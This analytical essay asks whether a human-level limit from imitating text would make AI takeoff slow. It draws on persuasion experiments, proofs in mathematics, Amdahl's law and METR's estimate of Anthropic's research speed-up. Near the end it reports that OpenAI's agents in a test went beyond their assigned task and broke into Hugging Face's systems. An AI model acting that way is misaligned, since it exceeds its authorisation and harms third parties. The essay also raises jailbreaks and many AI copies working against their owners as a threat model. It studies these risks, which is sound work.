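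Ordinary people recruited online moved opinion by 4.7 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. On the same measure, the winners of a persuasion tournament moved it by 7.2 points and the debaters by 8.3. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap only slightly. Across both experiments, none of the human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

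The AI's lead came from how much it wrote. Debaters typically took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 almost at once. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. In a separate experiment at normal speed, it raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers.

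For someone running an election campaign, the AI is better than the best people, at least by text message. But the slowed-down version is more informative about whether AI has a ceiling, because it separates the quality of the arguments from their number. At equal speed and length, the AI was level with some of the best debaters in the world after a good deal of practice. This is roughly what we would expect if there were a human-level limit.

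Persuasion is also easier to judge than it seems, because asking people whether an argument changed their minds measures it almost directly. By contrast, people's ratings are a poor guide to whether a legal brief is sound. When developers train a model on which answers people prefer, they may be training it in something close to persuasion.

### Does checking predict who is ahead?

| Field | Human comparison | Result | Date | How people check it |
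|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished maths problems | The mathematicians who had solved them | Best AI solved 6 of 10 | June 2026 | Experts read each proof |
| Hard Erdős conjectures | Nobody had settled them | GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of 68 at $300 each | September 2026 | A program checks the proof |
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | Unsolved for about 90 years | OpenAI's agents produced a proof | September 2026 | A program checks the proof |
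| Riemann hypothesis | Unsolved since 1859 | Alpöge and Claude proved it | November 2026 | A program checks the proof |
| AI research with a fixed score | Human experts | Agents ahead on several tasks | 2026 | A program computes the score |
| Open-ended AI research | The standard of a top conference | Authors rejected both papers | Summer 2026 | Experts review at length |
| Persuasion by text | Elite debaters | AI ahead, but level with coached debaters at human speed and length | June 2026 | A survey after each chat |
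| Predicting experiments | Scientists, about 20% right | Models, 14–26% right | 2026 | Someone runs the experiment |

The prediction holds up fairly well. In the table, AI has clearly surpassed what people had achieved only in fields where a program can check the answer, with the exception of persuasion. Its lead there disappears when speeds are equal. The last row comes from the test by Sehwag and colleagues.

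However, the rows compare different models. The AI systems behind the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs were internal and newer than anything Kirgis and colleagues tested. GPT-5.6 Sol failed at open-ended research, but it also settled none of the 68 Erdős conjectures, many of which an unreleased model had settled by early October. Until someone gives that model the two NeurIPS questions, we won't know whether models lag at open-ended research or were only tested on it earlier. The contrast within AI research is better evidence, since agents from about the same period beat experts at the scored tasks and failed at the open-ended ones.

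Mathematics has other advantages. It needs no laboratory, most of its literature is available as text, and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes run alone. Companies have a commercial reason to choose such problems, because a verified proof is good advertising. If they put as much effort into contract law, progress there might be faster than the prediction implies.

AI may also be better than it appears in fields where work is hard to check. If an AI wrote a better business plan than any person could, its owners would have trouble proving it, and reviewers might even mark it down for being unfamiliar. An unread proof of 17 million lines would have been worthless without Lean to check it. Nobody knows how large this effect is, but it can't account for the two rejected papers, whose faults were obvious to both human and AI reviewers.

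None of these results tests imitation alone, because every system in the table went through some kind of reinforcement learning after it learned from text. TechSpot links the recent progress in mathematics to training on tasks with a clear pass or fail. The better evidence on imitation alone is older and more modest. A small model trained only on text beat neuroscientists at picking out real results, and chess models trained on weak players' games reached average strength. A supporter of the human-level limit can still argue that copying human text takes a model only so far. But in mathematics, it has become hard to defend the next step of the argument, that developers would be slow to find a replacement for the missing text.

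## Would this route make takeoff slow?

AI could keep improving fast in mathematics while it improves slowly in fields such as law. Whether that would count as a slow takeoff depends on which change we measure, because the quality of an AI's thinking, the amount of thinking it does and its effect on the world can change at different speeds.

### How people measure takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to AI Impacts' summary of his definitions, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Herd expects the transition to take several years, which would make it moderate by Bostrom's definitions.

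Paul Christiano measures takeoff by economic growth instead, and calls it slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, so even his slow takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. He expects a slow takeoff because he thinks cruder versions of powerful AI will come first and be almost as useful. He has put the chance of a fast takeoff, by this measure, at about 30%.

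Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, measures takeoff from when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive work in the world economy to when it could do all of it. He gave about even odds that this would take less than three years and a one-in-ten chance of less than three months, though he called these numbers far from robust. He got a longer takeoff when he started from 20% of AI research instead, because he expects AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy.

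*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that economic measures can also make steady technical progress look sudden. Suppose AI produces 0.1% of world output and its output triples every year, while everything else grows by 3%. The whole economy grows by 3.2% in the first year, less than 5% in the third, 16% in the fifth and 129% in the eighth, although AI's output grows at the same rate throughout. This path would only just count as slow by Christiano's measure. Some critics would rather not measure takeoff by output, because people could lose control of AI before growth picks up.

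### A research staff of copies

Suppose AI stalls at the level of a top human AI researcher, but companies can run many fast copies of it. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson thinks the people behind the biggest innovations may number only in the "double digits", so let's say there are 50. Anthropic already runs about 30,000 research and engineering agents at once on its most-used internal platform, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports. Those agents aren't the equals of top researchers. But if they were, and if each thought ten times as fast as a person and worked 168 hours a week instead of 42, they would do as much thinking as

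$$30{,}000 \times 10 \times 4 = 1.2 \text{ million people}$$

That is 24,000 times as much as the original 50.

Research wouldn't go 24,000 times as fast, because the researchers would still have to wait for experiments. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the time a project takes goes on work that AI can speed up $s$ times, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

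$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the time that AI can speed up | That part goes 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 67% | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

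Amdahl's law may be too pessimistic about experiments, since clever researchers can choose better ones and stop hopeless ones early. Economists often use a formula that allows for this kind of substitution:

$$\text{speed} = L^{a} E^{1-a}$$

$L$ is how many times as much thinking the company does, $E$ is how many times as many experiments it can run, and $a$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much thinking matters. If $a = 0.5$ and the company does 24,000 times as much thinking but runs the same number of experiments, research goes about 155 times as fast. If half of research time goes to experiments that can't be shortened, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a factor of two. Nobody knows which formula is more accurate, so forecasts vary. Transformer mentions research based on interviews with AI researchers that put the speed-up at between 2 and 20 times, and says Davidson's estimates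 allow for a thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year.

The copies are also limited by computing power, because they run on chips that the company could have used for experiments. Running more of them can mean testing fewer ideas. Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic argue that chip factories, power grids and the connections between chips may now hold AI back more than intelligence does, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. Other parts of the work involve people outside the company. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating to acquire a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised.

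By Amdahl's law, the speed advantage that Herd was asked about in 2025 could shorten takeoff a little or a lot, depending on how much of the work AI speeds up. If AI makes half of the work 100 times as fast, ten years of progress takes about five years. If it makes 90% of the work that fast, the same progress takes just over one year.

Cheaper AI would also change the world outside research, and that change could be very rapid even if the quality of the AI's thinking stopped improving. If the price of a day's human-level work fell tenfold every year, a firm with a fixed budget could buy 1,000 times as much of it after three years. Firms could use it to write software, answer customers and design products, and world output might grow fast enough to count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's measure.

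### Has progress slowed near human level?

If human text set a firm limit, we would expect progress to slow as models approached it. The broadest measures show no such slowdown so far. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. Outlook Business reports that Claude managed tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in April 2026, and that the time horizon has been doubling roughly every four months. But METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The best models are now beyond the range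 that the test can reliably measure, so its results could easily fail to show a slowdown that began this year.

A rising time horizon also doesn't show whether a model thinks better than people do, because it measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model with a one-month horizon could do work that takes a person a month. Such a model would be extremely valuable, but its intelligence could still be limited to human level.

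Even a perfectly steady trend would be only weak evidence against the limit, because developers changed how they train models along the way. Suppose the best models gained 15 points in one year, 12 from better imitation and 3 from RL, and another 15 points two years later, 4 from imitation and 11 from RL. Nobody has published the real split, but in this example the total would look steady although imitation was running out. The argument would then be right about imitation but wrong that a replacement would take long to arrive, at least for the tasks that benchmarks measure. Those are mostly tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as programming problems, and RL works best on them. Decisions such as which lawsuit to settle are hard to include in a benchmark.

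AI took many years to get from the level of ordinary Go players to that of the best. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, discussed Go in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. One version of AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of its training. Greenblatt estimated that, at that rate, ten times the computation would improve a program by nearly 4 standard deviations of human Go skill. In practice, he expects an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations when AI is matching the top humans.

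He puts a skilled player about 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5 above it. If each tenfold increase in computation adds 4 standard deviations, getting from the first level to the second takes about 24 times as much computation. If it adds only 1.2, it takes nearly 40,000 times as much. These are rough guesses, but AlphaGo Zero never saw a human game, so none of the extra computation was due to running out of human examples. Takeoff could be slow because each step up takes much more computing power, whatever the limits of imitation.

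### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is one attempt to measure how much of AI research AI now does. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leading", AI does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had worked at this level for 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

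The index measures the share of the work that Claude led, but not how much faster the work went. If the 26% that Claude led had taken no time and the rest had gone at its old pace, research would have sped up by only a factor of 1.35. Claude's help with the rest presumably added to that speedup. The figures come from Anthropic's own records, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

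Dario Amodei made a stronger claim the same month in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* quotes him saying recursive self-improvement is already "starting to happen" across the industry, though not yet in fully autonomous form.

Other evidence from that time was less dramatic. Anthropic has set a threshold for AI speeding up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold, and the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reported no sustained twofold acceleration. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

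Anthropic then let METR check, and METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores and training data and interviewing employees. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that they concluded Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast by October 2026 as a year earlier (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). They plotted the scores of every model the company had built, including three internal ones better than any the public had seen, and the line became about twice as steep around October 2025. They attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

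METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause of the acceleration. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR didn't think they could explain why it had lasted. Outsiders can't properly check the 80% estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public report. It also covers only tasks that are easy to measure.

Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic has now largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. That depends on how you count. If progress doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI raised the pace from 1 to about 1.8, slightly below the twofold threshold. METR's range is too wide to tell which side of the threshold the company is on. This also makes the conflict with the earlier findings smaller than it looks, since a true speed-up of 1.3 or 1.5 times would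 be real but less than twofold.

The slope of Epoch AI's index hasn't doubled over the same period. This may be because the index leaves out unreleased models, or because one company can speed up without changing the pace of the whole industry.

METR's finding weakens the argument that a human-level limit would keep takeoff slow. The agents at Anthropic aren't better researchers than the best people, but they still seem to have sped the company up a good deal. As in the example with 30,000 copies, many AIs working at once can contribute before any of them surpasses a human researcher.

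Even so, takeoff can be slow if the pace of progress doubles. Suppose ten years of progress at the 2025 pace separate human-level AI from far superhuman AI. At twice that pace, takeoff lasts five years. If the pace keeps doubling every year, so that companies make two years of progress in the first year, four in the second and eight in the third, takeoff lasts two and a half years. Both are still slow in Herd's sense. At 20 times the 2025 pace, takeoff lasts six months, and Herd would be wrong. The ten years are only an assumption, and the pace will keep rising only if better AI keeps speeding up research even as improvements get harder to find.

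### A sudden takeoff by other means

Steven Byrnes accepts much of the case for a human-level limit but expects a very fast takeoff. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he writes that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text. This gives them impressive abilities quickly but no clear way to go much further. He doesn't think they will ever become superintelligent, and expects superintelligence to come instead from an AI that learns more like a brain.

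His main evidence is the human brain. A fairly small genome contains the instructions for building it, and people invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to its design. He concludes that a fairly simple learning algorithm can master almost anything, and that researchers haven't found it yet.

Like AlphaZero, an AI that used this algorithm would have to work its way up to human level without copying people. Byrnes thinks most of the research would go into getting it to do anything impressive at all, and that an AI able to reach human understanding unaided could surpass it with a little more training. He guesses that this last stretch would take at most 30 person-years of research, and cites a forecast of millions of person-years for language models. He expects it to take between zero and two calendar years, and wouldn't rule out a single training run. He also thinks one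 gaming graphics card might have enough computing power to train such an AI to human level.

Byrnes uses the idea behind the slow-takeoff argument to reach the opposite conclusion. If a learner never imitated human text, nothing in particular happens when it reaches human level, so there is no reason to expect its progress to slow there.

Byrnes argues that such a powerful algorithm could have gone undiscovered because people sometimes miss simple and valuable ideas for a long time, such as putting wheels on suitcases. In 2025 he also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, whose proof he thought might turn out to be short and elegant. The first proof was 17 million lines long, though a simpler one may exist. The proof also bears on his prediction that language models will help find the new algorithm only in the way search engines and programming tools do, because Claude's contribution to it went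 well beyond what a search engine does.

Greenblatt's main objection is that a weaker version of the new AI would come first. He expects someone to use a far larger cluster to train a less efficient system that automates big parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine early versions with language models or train them on human examples, which would make progress smoother. Greenblatt expects takeoff to last from about six months to a few years, and gives some weight to a decade. He says this doesn't depend much on whether language models reach AGI.

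Byrnes thought imitation would interfere with learning. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means, and she would learn less if she automatically repeated it. Greenblatt replied that people do learn from imitation, and that AI could learn more from it than they do because it can see far more examples.

Another commenter argued that evolution must have built the brain from many parts that were each useful when they appeared, so partial copies should be useful too. But engineers who copy a finished machine don't follow the order in which its inventors improved it. A further reply pointed out that someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

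Much of the dispute depends on how useful the versions before AGI would be. Christiano considers the comparison between chimpanzees and humans the best argument for a fast takeoff. If the AI just before AGI were like a chimpanzee, it wouldn't be worth much, and its successor would come as a shock. He finds the comparison weak because evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas companies will try to make every version of their AI useful. That is probably right for most software, but it may be less true of an AI that learns on the job. One reader of Astral Codex Ten imagined an assistant that learned 100 times more slowly than a person. No employer would bother to show it a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of 5 or 10. Such an assistant could improve for years with few customers and then become useful fairly quickly.

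Scott Alexander disagrees with people who find the need for a new kind of AI reassuring. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he estimates how long it will take to arrive by assuming that the wait so far is a typical part of the whole wait. If $a$ years have passed since the last comparable breakthrough, the chance of waiting at least $t$ more is

$$\frac{a}{a+t}$$

The Transformer is nine years old, so this rule gives a 50% chance of an equally important idea within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an idea as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years. The rule uses no information about AI except these two dates, so it is better at showing that a long wait isn't certain than at predicting how long the wait will be.

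Alexander expects companies to look seriously for a new approach only if language models stop improving. He thinks that after a few months of confusion, progress would continue from where language models stopped, at about the same rate. This prediction conflicts with Byrnes's view, and Alexander's own essay gives a reason to doubt it. He notes that most of the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, whereas a company could now give a new idea enormous computing power immediately. If so, the new AI might skip the slow early years that made language models' progress look smooth.

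### What a slow passage would be worth

In a slow takeoff, developers would have more time to find faults in each model before they built the next. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the example of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Developers can now fix a jailbreak in the next version. CeSIA warns that in a fast takeoff, a model could become too powerful to modify safely before developers had fixed its weaknesses, so they might have to find every such weakness in advance.

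Faster AI research leaves developers less time to act on what they learn about each model. Suppose a thorough investigation of a new model takes four months. If a new generation arrives every year, developers have eight months left to act on the results. If one arrives every three months, they will have used the model to build its successor before they finish investigating it.

Herd values slow progress mainly near human level, where it might give people a warning before AI can outsmart them. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* similarly hoped that AIs able to teach themselves would "learn badly before they learn well", so that people could watch it happen and take it seriously.

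Herd is probably right that the early part matters most, but there may be no single moment when AI becomes able to outsmart us. AI already surpasses people at some kinds of mathematics and can match elite debaters, but it is still poor at open-ended research. An AI that is much better than its supervisors at breaking into computers could be dangerous even if it is worse than them at running a business. Progress near human level could therefore be slow on average but still too fast in the skill that makes an AI dangerous.

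Something like Herd's warning came in 2026. It changed what AI companies said and some of what they did, but it didn't persuade everyone who could have slowed AI development. During a test, OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task and carried out cyberattacks, breaking into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei cited the incident in September when he called for slower progress. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI paused some of its training. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

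The extra time helps only if people use it. Companies that expect a slow takeoff may put off precautions, and their customers may come to depend on AI before anyone knows how to make it safe. The AI researcher Gary Marcus doubts that the companies mean what they say about slowing down. When Anthropic called in June for the world to have the option of a pause, he described the call as rhetoric that required no sacrifice from the company ahead of its stock market listing.

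If AIs get smarter only slowly, people could also overlook the growth in their number. A million copies of a human-level AI working together against their owners would be a serious threat, even if none of them was smarter than the people trying to stop them. A government that waited for signs of superhuman thinking might act too late.

A slow passage is even less reassuring in Byrnes's scenario. He thinks researchers have to work out how to make brain-like AI safe while it is still obscure and good only for toy demonstrations, because there may be no time afterwards. Years of gradual progress in language models would give them more time. But developers would also learn during those years to expect failures to start small and to fix them in the next version, and neither habit would help much if the new AI went from unimpressive to superhuman in a single training run.
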